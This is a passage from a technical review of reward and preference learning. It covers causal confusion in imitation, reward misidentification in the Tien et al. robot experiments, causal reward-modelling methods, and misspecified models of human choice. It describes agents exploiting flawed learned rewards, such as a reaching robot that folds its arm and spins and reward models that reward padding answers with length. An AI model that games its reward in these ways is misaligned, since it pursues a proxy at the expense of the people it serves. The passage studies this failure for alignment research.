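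Both methods use only variables that pass the sequential criterion. Calculating these variables for a full task of 2,000 steps took over four hours. Tagor and colleagues therefore run the calculation on a window of a few steps and reuse the result, which takes seconds. They proved that this is valid if the causal structure is the same at every step and confounding doesn't reach back beyond the window.

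They tested the methods on simulated ants and humanoids that had to walk through mazes in hidden wind or earth tremors. The agents lacked one measurement that the demonstrator had, and had a misleading sensor in its place. The wind or tremors then changed between the demonstrations and the test. The table shows how often each agent reached the goal:

| | Ant, medium maze | Ant, large maze | Humanoid, medium maze | Humanoid, large maze |
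|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 87.6% | 55.9% | 33.8% | 7.0% |
| Copying with valid inputs | 77.9% | 39.8% | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| Ruan's adversarial method | 74.1% | 7.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Causal SQIL | 90.7% | 45.0% | 24.7% | 8.0% |
| Causal IQ-Learn | 84.3% | 58.9% | 19.1% | 3.0% |
| Best agent that used the misleading sensor | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.4% | 5.0% |

The last column shows little about the methods, because the demonstrator itself rarely succeeded and each agent had only 100 attempts. In the other mazes, the choice of inputs mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The theory doesn't fully explain this success, because the demonstrator used a measurement that the agents lacked, which violates strict imitability.

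When the wind was the same as in the demonstrations, agents that used the misleading sensor did about as well as the others, and sometimes better. A developer who tested them only under those conditions would have had no reason to reject them. Leaving out a sensor can also reduce performance. When the wind disturbed the compass only slightly (15% of full strength), the ordinary adversarial agent reached the goal of the medium maze 80.5% of the time, against 76.6% for the version without the compass. In the large maze, even with this slight disturbance, the best agent that used the compass reached the goal only 21.2% of the time, against 51.8% for Causal SQIL.

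### Causal knowledge about people

Tagor and colleagues' methods need the causal diagram in advance. They had it because they built the simulations, in which the demonstrators were trained policies, not people. They warn that if the diagram lacks an arrow from a hidden variable to the action, the agent may choose the wrong inputs. Shao and colleagues don't need a full diagram, but they assume that the noise is added to the action and that someone can supply k or an upper limit on it. They write that k generally can't be verified from data, although statistical tests can check it indirectly. They also consider their method unsuitable for much of healthcare, where hidden variables rarely have such simple effects.

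A diagram of people's choices has to include what they noticed. An airline could probably find this out for its pricing staff if they work from a fixed set of reports. A partial diagram is also useful. Researchers know that drivers watch tail lights, so they can include the lights in the diagram even if they didn't record them. The back-door criterion will then show that copying the drivers may fail. It won't reveal problems caused by influences that nobody thought of, such as a shopkeeper telling the courier that the path has flooded. The same applies when people compare two options and a hidden variable influences both the options and their judgement.

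An experiment can reveal a hidden influence that nobody suspected. If the agent sent the courier by the path on 20 days chosen at random, she would lose 12 minutes on about 10 of the trips, although in the records she had never lost any time on the path. Over the 20 days, she would lose about 80 minutes compared with choosing for herself.

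## Learned rewards that track correlates of what people value

A learned reward can go wrong even when the records contain every relevant variable. A reward model is a function that scores options to predict people's judgements. Developers usually test one by holding back some judgements during training and counting how many the model predicts correctly. A model that rewards a correlate will pass this test as easily as one that rewards the feature that causes the judgements, as long as the two remain correlated in the held-back data.

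In the courier's records, grass and darkness always occur together, so a reward model with an 8-minute penalty for grass predicts her choices exactly as well as one with an 8-minute penalty for darkness.

Suppose the town now puts lamps along one path, and that taking the road instead adds 4 minutes to her trip. If she minds grass, the odds that she takes the road are exp(0.347 × (8 − 4)) = 4, so she takes it 80% of the time. If she minds darkness, the lit path has no drawback, so the odds are exp(0.347 × (0 − 4)) = ¼ and she takes the road 20% of the time. Each trip by the lit path multiplies the odds in favour of darkness by 4, and each trip by road divides them by 4. After ten trips, eight of them by the path, an agent that started with even odds would put them at 4,096 to 1 in favour of darkness, whereas her 200 earlier trips would have left them even.

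### When comparisons can separate two features

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, ask when people's past judgements of a language model's answers show how they would judge new ones. They treat each prompt and pair of answers as a treatment in a medical trial, and the person's choice as the outcome. Their main conditions are:

- **No confounding.** Nothing hidden influences both which texts people see and how they judge them. This can fail when people write their own prompts. For example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other people do.
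- **Sufficient features.** A limited set of features captures everything in the texts that affects the reward.
- **Full coverage.** Every combination of those features has some chance of appearing.

If these conditions hold, an agent can use past pairs of answers to predict how people will on average judge a new pair with the same features. The courier's records don't meet the coverage condition, because they contain only two of the four combinations of surface and light. Language data have similar gaps. For instance, questions about work tend to get formal answers, so it is hard to tell whether people like the formality. When two features nearly always occur together, separating their effects takes a lot of data.

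Even with full coverage, a learned reward can give weight to a correlate if the agent measures the causal feature badly. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates people who judge answers only by their content. The reward model receives the exact length of each answer but only a noisy measure of its content.

Suppose that people's judgements equal twice the content, that content and length each have a variance of 1, and that the correlation between them is 0.8. If the measure of content adds noise with a variance of 0.36, the best linear prediction of the judgements gives measured content a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.8. Length gets this weight because it carries information about content that the noisy measure misses. More data will not remove the weight on length, because these weights give the best predictions. But if the prediction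 is used as a reward, padding an answer by one unit of length raises the reward by 0.8 without helping the reader.

### Three robots and 52,326 comparisons

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of this problem in rewards learned from comparisons. The study used three simulated robot arms. One had to move its tip to a target, another had to feed a person with a spoon, and the third had to scratch an itch on a person's arm.

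Each task had a known true reward, so the researchers could generate the comparisons without asking people. They trained an expert policy on the true reward, then had it take random actions between 0 and 100% of the time to produce runs of varying quality. They labelled the run with the higher true reward in each pair as better. The 324 runs gave 52,326 pairs. The researchers trained a neural network on these pairs to learn a reward, then used reinforcement learning to train a new policy on that reward.

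| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate, trained on the learned reward | Success rate, trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the bad policies higher than the good ones, so a failure of reinforcement learning can't explain these results. In the reaching task, the learned reward gave 45.0 to the policy trained on it and 3.4 to the policy trained on the true reward. The true reward gave the same policies −42.7 and −5.6, respectively. Tien and colleagues use the term reward misidentification for cases where a learned reward predicts held-out judgements well but produces bad behaviour when an agent optimises it.

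The feeding robot's mistake was about distance. Let x be the spoon's position in centimetres, with the mouth at 0 and the space in front of the face negative. The distance part of the true reward behaves like −|x|, which is highest at the mouth and falls in both directions. Nearly all the recorded runs approached from the front, where −|x| and x are equal, so a reward model that had learned x would rank those runs correctly. But with the spoon 10 cm behind the mouth, the true reward would be −10 and the learned reward +10, higher than the 0 for reaching the mouth. In the experiment, the learned reward did keep rising past the mouth, which encouraged the robot to move the spoon behind the person's head.

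The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the training data, faster joint movement was correlated with slightly higher rewards, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. Spinning moved the joints much faster than in most of the data, so even this small weight produced a large reward. The same model correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach when the arm wasn't spinning.

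More comparisons helped in one task. The feeding robot succeeded 5.7% of the time after 780 comparisons, 43.7% after 7,140 and 60.3% after 52,326. The other two robots never succeeded more than 10% of the time. But Tien and colleagues also tried a simulated running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed, and its learned reward was roughly correct with the two larger datasets.

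### What made the errors worse

Tien and colleagues then tried removing distractors from the reward model's inputs. Distractors are features that have no effect on the true reward, such as joint angles. In the reaching task, the policy improved steadily as they removed more of them. Removing them didn't help in the feeding task, because the model's main error was that it had learned the wrong formula for the spoon's distance from the mouth, which does affect the true reward.

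Label errors also led to worse policies. In one test, a simulated person chose by noisy rationality with β = 1, which made fewer than 3% of the labels wrong. The reward model's test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the resulting policy was far worse. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons produced worse policies than models with 98.5%.

In another test, the reward model for the feeding task had no information about what happened to the food. The robot trained on this reward brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4% of the time. A robot that lacked the same information but was trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time. The reward model therefore needed this information to learn what made feeding successful, even though the robot could do the task without it.

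The scratching task was difficult even with perfect labels, no distractors and every causal feature visible. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The reward model had all this information but did not learn to combine it. Adding a single input that recorded whether a scratch had happened improved performance sharply.

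### Why a small error can cost a lot

Let J(π) be the true reward that a policy π earns and Ĵ(π) its reward according to the model. If π\* is the best policy and π̂ is the one that scores highest on the learned reward, then

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The left side is the agent's regret, the true reward it loses by not following the best policy. The right side is the amount by which the model underestimates the best policy, plus the amount by which it overestimates the agent's own. The inequality holds because π̂ scores at least as high as π\* on the learned reward.

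A test on held-back data measures the average error in the situations in the data. It measures neither of these amounts, because the agent may spend its time in other situations. If some situation comes up C times as often under the agent's policy as in the data, an average error of ε in the data could mean an error of up to Cε under the policy.

For example, suppose a larger set of 1,000 records includes one trip through an alley that is paved but unlit. The courier minds darkness, but the agent has learned that she minds grass. Its reward is wrong by 8 minutes on that trip and correct on all the others, so its average error is 0.008 minutes. Roadworks then make the alley available on every trip, and taking it saves 5 minutes. The agent sends her through it every time, so on each trip she saves 5 minutes but loses comfort worth 8 minutes to her. C is 1,000, and the error under the policy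 is 8 minutes.

Optimisation makes such errors more likely to matter, because an agent that looks for the highest score tends to find options whose scores overstate their value. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues show more generally that a small average error in the reward does not guarantee small regret, because optimisation moves the policy to states that the data did not cover.

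Tien and colleagues measured this change directly. They used a distance between reward functions called EPIC, which ignores differences that can't affect the best policy, such as potential shaping. For each learned reward, they computed its distance from the true reward twice, once over the situations in the training data and once over those that the robot reached during reinforcement learning. The table shows two separate comparisons:

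| Reward model | Distance from the true reward, training data | Distance from the true reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |

In both comparisons, the reward that looked better on the training data was worse where the robot went. The differences between perfect and noisy labels are small and come from only three training runs each.

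Language models can show the same gap. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of reward model on pairs of solutions to mathematical problems. A standard one picked the better solution 67.9% of the time, and one called InfoRM 66.1%. The researchers then used each to train a language model that initially solved 66.9% of the problems. Training with the standard reward model raised this to 67.8%, while training with InfoRM lowered it to 48.0%, although the reward InfoRM predicted stayed high. InfoRM is a competitor to Yang and colleagues' own method, and other researchers might have got better results from it. Even so, a developer who compared the two reward models only by accuracy would have expected the resulting language models to perform similarly.

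Tien and colleagues tried two obvious fixes on their robots. First, they penalised a robot for entering situations unlike the training data, using a second network to detect them. This made performance worse, because the robot could also exploit errors in that network. Second, they kept collecting comparisons as the robot learned. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with the existing runs and with each other, and updated the reward. The reward model's accuracy stayed high, but the robot still performed badly.

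### Rewriting answers to change one feature

If grass and darkness always occur together, telling them apart requires information that the comparisons lack. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, get it from a language model. Their method, Crome, works as follows:

1. A language model lists the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer to a given question, such as accuracy and relevance. This list is the causal rubric.
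2. The language model rewrites existing answers to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The better version of each pair gets the label "preferred".
3. The method takes pairs of answers, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer is any use there, so a difference in score could come only from features such as length or style.
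4. A reward model trains on the original comparisons together with the new pairs that an ordinary reward model found difficult.

Nobody has to list the correlates in advance, which helps because there may be a great many. Srivastava and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of correlates. The proof assumes that each rewrite flips exactly one causal attribute and that changing a causal attribute never changes a correlate. They acknowledge that real rewrites break the second assumption. For example, a clearer answer is often longer, so a reward model trained on a pair meant to teach clarity also learns to favour length. The tied pairs are partly meant to undo this.

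With one base model, Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 81.2% to 87.8%, while the best competing method reached 82.5%. Most of the gain came from safety and reasoning questions, but accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly. Crome was more accurate than the competing method on 21 of 23 kinds of altered text, such as paraphrases and answers with irrelevant code added.

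Accuracy alone doesn't show what happens under optimisation, so Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of several answers from a language model. When the reward models chose from 32 answers, GPT-4 rated Crome's choice better 45% of the time and the ordinary reward model's better 22% of the time. Crome's lead grew as the number of answers rose from 4 to 32, which is encouraging because choosing among more answers optimises the reward more strongly, though still much less than reinforcement learning does.

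Crome's list of causal features and its labels on the rewritten pairs both reflect the language model's judgement of what makes an answer good. For the courier, a similar method might describe the same path with and without lamps and label the lit version as better, without using any of her own choices. The agent would then learn correctly if she minds darkness, but it would learn something false about her if she minds grass and likes a quiet, dark walk. The approach is safer for accuracy, which almost everyone wants from an answer, than for matters of taste.

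### Splitting the representation

Yang and colleagues propose CausalRM, a method meant to find the causal features using only people's comparisons. A language model represents a prompt and its answer as a long list of numbers. CausalRM trains an encoder to divide this information into two parts, labelled causal and non-causal, and computes the reward from the causal part alone. Another network learns to predict people's choices from the non-causal part, while the encoder learns to make those predictions fail. The two parts together must be enough to reconstruct the original numbers, and a penalty limits how much information each part holds.

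This procedure sorts information by whether it predicts people's choices, not by whether it causes them. In the courier's records, grass and darkness predict her choices equally well. The encoder can't leave either one in the non-causal part, because the further network would use it, and the training provides no basis for choosing which of the two should determine the reward. CausalRM therefore can't identify the causal feature in cases like this, where doing so is most needed.

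CausalRM reduced the influence of some correlates in practice. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in a training set and 20% of the rejected ones. They tested the reward models on pairs in which preferred and rejected answers were equally likely to begin with the phrase. The standard reward model's accuracy was 11.4 percentage points lower than after training on unaltered data, while CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower.

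The theory behind the method doesn't fully explain this result. In 64% of the training pairs only the preferred answer had the phrase, and in 4% only the rejected one did. The phrase was a good predictor of which answer was preferred, so by the method's own criterion it belonged in the causal part. The limit on information may have kept it out, but InfoRM has a similar limit and its accuracy still fell by 4.0 points.

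The language model trained with CausalRM also solved more of the mathematical problems: 74.0%, against 67.8% with the standard reward model and 72.5% with the best of the others. CausalRM's rewards barely changed with answer length, while the other reward models gave noticeably lower scores to longer answers. These results are good reasons to use CausalRM, but they don't show that its "causal" part contains only causes.

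### Asking people for their reasons

A person who compares two runs of a robot may know which feature mattered and can give it as a reason. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* represents runs and reasons as vectors, which are lists of numbers of the same length that can be treated as directions in space. The method splits each run's vector into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it. Training attributes the person's preference to the part along the reason. In a strict version, the remaining parts of the two runs must receive the same reward. In a looser version, they only have to matter less than the parts along the reason.

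If the courier says that a path is "too dark", the agent should attribute the whole 8-minute penalty to darkness. But it still has to learn what "dark" looks like. If every dark path it has seen is also grassy, it could learn that "dark" means grassy and still fit every comparison and reason perfectly.

The main experiments avoided this problem by using several tasks. A simulated robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes in one task and place the larger cube in a bin in another. The larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. The reason was always that the cube was larger, so size was the only feature that fitted the reason in both tasks.

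The researchers then swapped the colours. In the picking task, a reward model trained on both tasks without reasons chose the better run 60% of the time, and the strict version of the new method did so 82% of the time. In the placing task, the figures were 82% and 94%. Both models were trained on the same comparisons, so the improvement came from the reasons. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, the strict version still chose the better run 78% of the time in the picking task.

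The strict version works less well when people have many different reasons. In a test with varied reasons and misleading background colours, the looser version predicted 79% of comparisons correctly in one task after the colours changed, compared with 71% for the strict version and 37% for a model without reasons.

Here the list of causal features comes from the people whose preferences the agent is learning, which makes this method the best suited of the three to matters of taste. Its weakness is that the reasons people give have to be true. In these experiments a program generated the reasons from the known reward, so they always named something that contributed to it. People may give the first reason that comes to mind. If a courier says "too muddy" in July, for example, the agent could look for the wrong feature. The experiments don't show how much harm it would do if some of the reasons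 were mistaken.

### Choosing which runs to compare

An agent can also look for comparisons that distinguish between the possible explanations. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid-world tasks to test this in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. In some, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In runs that go straight to the goal and stop there, still water predicts success, so a reward model may learn to reward still water. The agent can then earn that reward by standing still anywhere.

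Their method keeps a range of possible reward models and picks the recorded run whose ranking would rule out the most of them. It places that run in order among the runs already ranked, so each answer also determines the outcome of many comparisons that nobody had to make. In a version of the water task with lava to avoid, the resulting policy earned an average of 17.7, against 8.7 with randomly chosen comparisons, mostly because the reward model settled on the wrong feature less often. The evidence is modest. The experiments used five training runs per task and almost no noise in the answers, and two of the six tasks showed little or no improvement.

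This method can choose only among runs that already exist. It works in the water task if some recorded run stops in the wrong place, because ranking that run shows that still water isn't enough. The courier has never walked a lit grass path, so no selection of her old trips would reveal which feature she minds. To fill gaps like this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend targeted interventions when collecting data. The agent could ask the courier to compare two routes that differ only in their lighting, or the town could put up the lamps.

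## Errors in the model of how people choose

Asking the courier better questions doesn't help if the agent misinterprets her answers. Most of the methods described so far assume noisy rationality when they interpret her choices. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that data from real people differ observably from data that the standard models generate. These models are therefore misspecified, meaning no setting of their parameters describes the person correctly.

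More data averages out random noise, but it does not remove the error caused by a misspecified model. Suppose the agent knows β and estimates the courier's dislike of the path from trips on which the road adds 8 minutes. If its behaviour model is correct, its estimate will typically be off by about 0.6 minutes after 100 trips and by about 0.06 after 10,000. If the model is wrong, the estimate still converges, but to the wrong number.

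### Mistakes that more data do not correct

Suppose the courier thinks every detour by road is 3 minutes shorter than it is. She takes each route half the time when the road adds 8 minutes, but she thinks it adds 5, so avoiding the path is worth only 5 minutes to her. The agent assumes she knows the true times and infers 8 minutes. It then sends her on 7-minute detours, each of which leaves her worse off by the equivalent of 2 minutes. Checking the model's predictions won't reveal the mistake, because her odds of taking a road that adds d minutes are exp(β(5 − (d − 3))), which equals the model's prediction of exp(β(8 − d)) for every d.

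Present bias makes a person choose differently depending on how close a reward is. Suppose the courier values eating a pastry at 6 and the sluggishness she feels one step later at −10. Hyperbolic discounting, a common model of this bias, divides a reward t steps away by 1 + kt. With k = 1, the pastry is worth 6 − 10/2 = +1 to her at the counter, so she buys it. Two steps earlier it is worth 6/3 − 10/4 = −0.5, so she would rather take a street that avoids the bakery. An ordinary discount factor can't produce this reversal, because each step of distance shrinks both values in the same proportion.

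Suppose a woman takes a detour to avoid a bakery on her rounds, but buys a pastry when she starts next to it. An agent that assumes noisy rationality has to treat either the purchase or the detour as a random error. If most of her rounds start next to the bakery, it will conclude that she likes pastries and send her past more bakeries. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) instead infers a person's preferences and biases together, by explicitly modelling biases such as hyperbolic discounting.

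The agent can also be wrong about which options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study this kind of error, which can be catastrophic, in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. Suppose the footbridge that the courier has never heard of would save her 10 minutes on every trip. If the agent assumes that she knows about it, 200 trips without a crossing have a 50% chance of happening only if her dislike of the bridge is equivalent to about 26 minutes of travel. The error grows with more data, and after 2,000 trips the figure is about 33 minutes.

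Short records of long plans cause similar errors. In *Model mis-specification and inverse reinforcement learning* (2017), Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans give the example of someone who studies every night to do well in a test. If the courier takes a hilly route for three weeks because she is training for a race, and the records stop before the race, the agent will infer that she likes hills. A thousand more records like these would support the same conclusion, but one that continued past the race and showed her going back to the flat route would count against it.

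### Inferring preferences and biases together

If the agent doesn't know how the courier's choices go wrong, it could try to learn that from her behaviour as well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't settle the question, even with a preference for simple explanations. Their argument goes as follows:

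1. Describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward, and p is a planner, which turns any reward into a policy and contains all her rationality and biases. A pair fits if p(R) = π, her actual policy. Suppose the agent knows π perfectly, including what she would do in situations that have never come up.
2. Every reward belongs to some pair that fits, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π.
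3. Any pair that fits has an opposite that fits equally well. Let −p be the planner that does for each reward what p would do for its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. If p maximises R, then −p minimises −R.
4. Now prefer the simplest pair, where simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). The opposite pair only needs a couple of extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original.
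5. Some useless pairs are about as simple as a pair can be. Applying p to R produces π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π itself. "She wants nothing and always does π" adds almost nothing to π.
6. The sensible pair, the one that matches people's judgements about what is rational, is probably more complex. It contains extra information, such as how strong each of her biases is.

Noisy rationality gives a short example of step 3. If both β and every reward change sign, exp((−β)(−r)) = exp(βr), so the probabilities stay the same. The courier's records therefore fit all of these explanations:

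| What she wants | How she chooses | What an agent serving that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| To save time and avoid the path | Usually takes the better route | Plan routes that suit her |
| To waste time and use the path | Usually takes the worse route | Send her the long way round, over grass where possible |
| To do exactly what she already does | Always does what is most rewarding at that moment | Copy her |
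| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine | Anything |

Watching her in a second environment can't settle this, because the agent already knows what she would do in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann also use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that the possible loss is large. If the reward could be anything, then for any policy the agent might follow, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the greatest regret possible.

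Steps 1 to 3 are easy to prove. Steps 4 and 5 hold for any programming language that can express operations like "reverse the sign" briefly, as ordinary languages can. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't help single out the sensible pair. Step 6 is a conjecture, for which Armstrong and Mindermann offer evidence but no proof. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to include such details for every bias. But the argument doesn't depend much on step 6, because even if the sensible pair were among the simplest, the agent would have no reason to prefer it to its opposite.

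### The assumptions people share

People judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and weren't learned from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions are about what counts as a reasonable reward or approximately rational behaviour. An agent could use the same assumptions.

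Observing a person's brain as well as their behaviour might reduce the number of assumptions needed. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one hand that Bob could hold would beat hers, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and thinks, based on the cards, that she will probably win, or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing and his confidence has convinced her that he has the better hand. These rewards are opposites, but both lead her to call. If we could see that her decision used only the cards, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would need to know which parts of her brain represent the cards, and finding that out also requires assumptions.

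All inference needs assumptions, and a wrong one usually leads to a wrong prediction sooner or later. Here, though, every candidate pair of a reward and a model of how the courier chooses predicts the same behaviour, so nothing she does can show that the agent has picked the wrong pair. Asking her doesn't avoid the problem, because her answers are also behaviour, and to interpret them the agent has to assume that she knows what she wants and is telling the truth.

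In practice, weak assumptions rule out the most absurd pairs. Requiring β to be positive excludes a courier who wants to waste time and reliably fails. The difficult cases are those where people disagree about what is a bias and what is a preference. For example, they may disagree about whether the courier wants the pastry or wants to be someone who walks past it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people changed their minds about which of two choices was rational after hearing an argument. An agent that relies on shared assumptions will have the least guidance in these cases.

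The assumptions also determine what counts as manipulation. Suppose an app shows the courier misleading advertisements and she buys what they promote. If the agent assumes that she is rational regardless of what she has just seen, it must conclude that she wanted the product. It can conclude that the advertisements overrode her preferences only if it assumes that her reward stayed the same and her planning got worse. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise define overriding someone's preferences as putting them in a situation where their own policy leads to high regret.

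### How much error the inference can tolerate

An agent that makes sensible assumptions may still have a slightly wrong model of behaviour. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in the model are harmless when the agent has unlimited data from one environment. Their weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward in that environment, and their stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

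| Assumed behaviour model | Errors that leave the best policies correct | Errors that leave the whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | None | None |
| Noisy rationality | Any, if the best actions are still the most likely and every action has some chance | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong β |

Assuming that people are noisily rational leaves more room for error than assuming that they are perfectly rational. Suppose the courier chooses carefully in the morning and carelessly in the evening, while the agent assumes one β for the whole day. Her most likely action is still the best one at every hour, so the agent infers her best policy correctly. But it may rank the other policies wrongly, because it will mistake her evening carelessness for weaker preferences. This matters when the agent has to choose between two routes, neither of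 which is her best.

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor γ or a wrong transition model under either standard. This is a problem because researchers often set γ somewhat arbitrarily, and estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a small error in γ or the transition model can do a great deal of damage. In 2022 they had expected such an error to do little.

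They measured the error in the inferred reward with STARC, a distance between rewards. It is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. If the agent's γ differs even slightly from the person's, the largest possible error is at least 0.5. The same is true of the transition model.

The reason is that a reward can contain large amounts that cancel out over time, as in potential shaping. Suppose the path also requires a deposit of 900 now, and 1,000 is returned one step later. To a courier with γ = 0.9, the deposit is worth −900 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so it doesn't affect her choices. An agent that assumes γ = 0.91 values it at +10. Since she uses the path no more often than before, the agent concludes that the path has a further drawback of 10. With a deposit ten times as large, the imaginary drawback would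 be 100. Rare disasters have a similar effect when the transition model is wrong. If an outcome has a reward of −10,000, raising its assumed probability from 0.1% to 0.2% lowers the expected reward by 10.

Skalse and Abate also proved that when the observed behaviour contains small errors, no behaviour model in which actions change smoothly with the reward can guarantee a good result. This is because two rewards with nearly opposite rankings can produce almost the same policy. For example, if one route is better for the courier by 0.01 minutes, she takes it about 50.09% of the time. If the observed figure were 0.2 percentage points too low, the agent would conclude that the other route is better.

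That example is less alarming than the theorem, since she would lose only 0.01 minutes by taking the wrong route. STARC ignores the overall size of a reward, so reversing a trivial preference counts as much as reversing an important one. Ignoring size is reasonable if the person chooses almost at random about things that matter greatly to her. These are also worst-case results, so a single bad case removes the guarantee even if almost every other reward is safe. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the possible rewards might help, for instance by ruling out enormous deposits, but the agent would have to be sure that the true reward was within the limits.

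They also give the exact condition for an error to be tolerable. An agent that assumes noisy rationality will always infer a reward within a distance ε of the true one if and only if the person behaves like a noisily rational person whose reward is within ε of the true one. The courier who misjudges every detour by 3 minutes behaves exactly like someone who minds the path by 8 minutes instead of 5, so the harm depends on how differently those two rewards rank her options.

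### Conditions under which small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they began with a negative result. It applies when actions are continuous, such as choosing exactly when the courier sets off. Any finite set of records is then consistent with a person who differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose true reward is so far from the inferred one that the squared error is more than half the maximum that the range of possible rewards allows.

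The construction is contrived. It gives the person odd habits at exactly the moments in the records and nowhere else, so that she is likely to leave at 9:03 and 17 seconds but not a second later. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for a condition that excludes such people. They require that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Then

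average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The average is over the situations the person encounters.

Suppose the courier takes the road on 80% of trips with a certain detour, but the agent's model would predict 70% given her true reward. The divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.026. If β = 0.347 and the probabilities stay between 20% and 80%, c is about 0.019. The squared error is then at most 2.68, so the inferred dislike of the path is wrong by at most 1.64 minutes. The actual error would be about 1.56 minutes, the change in reward needed to raise the agent's prediction from 70% to 80%. If she took the road almost every time, c would be close to zero and the bound would be useless.

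Hong and colleagues derived further bounds for false beliefs about what actions cause and for myopia, which they model as a discount factor that is too low. The divergence grows at most in proportion to the size of either bias. The apparent conflict with Skalse and Abate arises because Hong and colleagues limit the size of the rewards and assume that only one reward fits the data best, whereas Skalse and Abate allow rewards of any size, including ones with huge deposits. The bound for myopia can be too loose to be useful. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, it allows a divergence of 4.4. For comparison, predicting 20% for a route the courier takes 80% of the time gives a divergence of only 0.83.

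The experiments are more encouraging than these numbers. In simulated grid worlds and a game called Lunar Lander, in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, the error in the inferred reward grew with the size of the bias, without sudden jumps. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a model that assumed near-perfect play gave the wrong landing target. The estimate steadily improved as the researchers mixed more of the players' actual behaviour into the model.

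This is evidence about an easy case, since the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the pad. The "actual behaviour" also came from a policy that the researchers had trained to copy all ten players. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether the curvature condition normally holds. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation problem in which it fails, and warn that someone who relied on the bound there could infer a catastrophically bad reward without knowing it.

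### When biased choices reveal more

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested how well an agent could infer the rewards of simulated people with various biases from their choices. Given the correct model of each bias, the agent often learned more from the biased people than from perfectly rational ones.

The courier's pastries show how this can happen. If she weighed present and future equally, she would never buy one, and the agent would learn only that the pleasure is smaller than the later cost, so the ratio of pleasure to cost could be anything from 0 to 1. If she has the present bias described above and the agent knows it, her purchase at the counter shows that the pleasure is more than half the later cost, and her earlier detour shows that it is less than three quarters. The ratio must then lie between 0.5 and 0.75, a range that contains the true value of 0.6.

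Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation, where a driver had to merge between two cars and the agent tried to infer which of four rewards the driver had. The agent's log loss is higher when it gives the true reward less probability, and giving all four equal probability produces a log loss of about 1.39.

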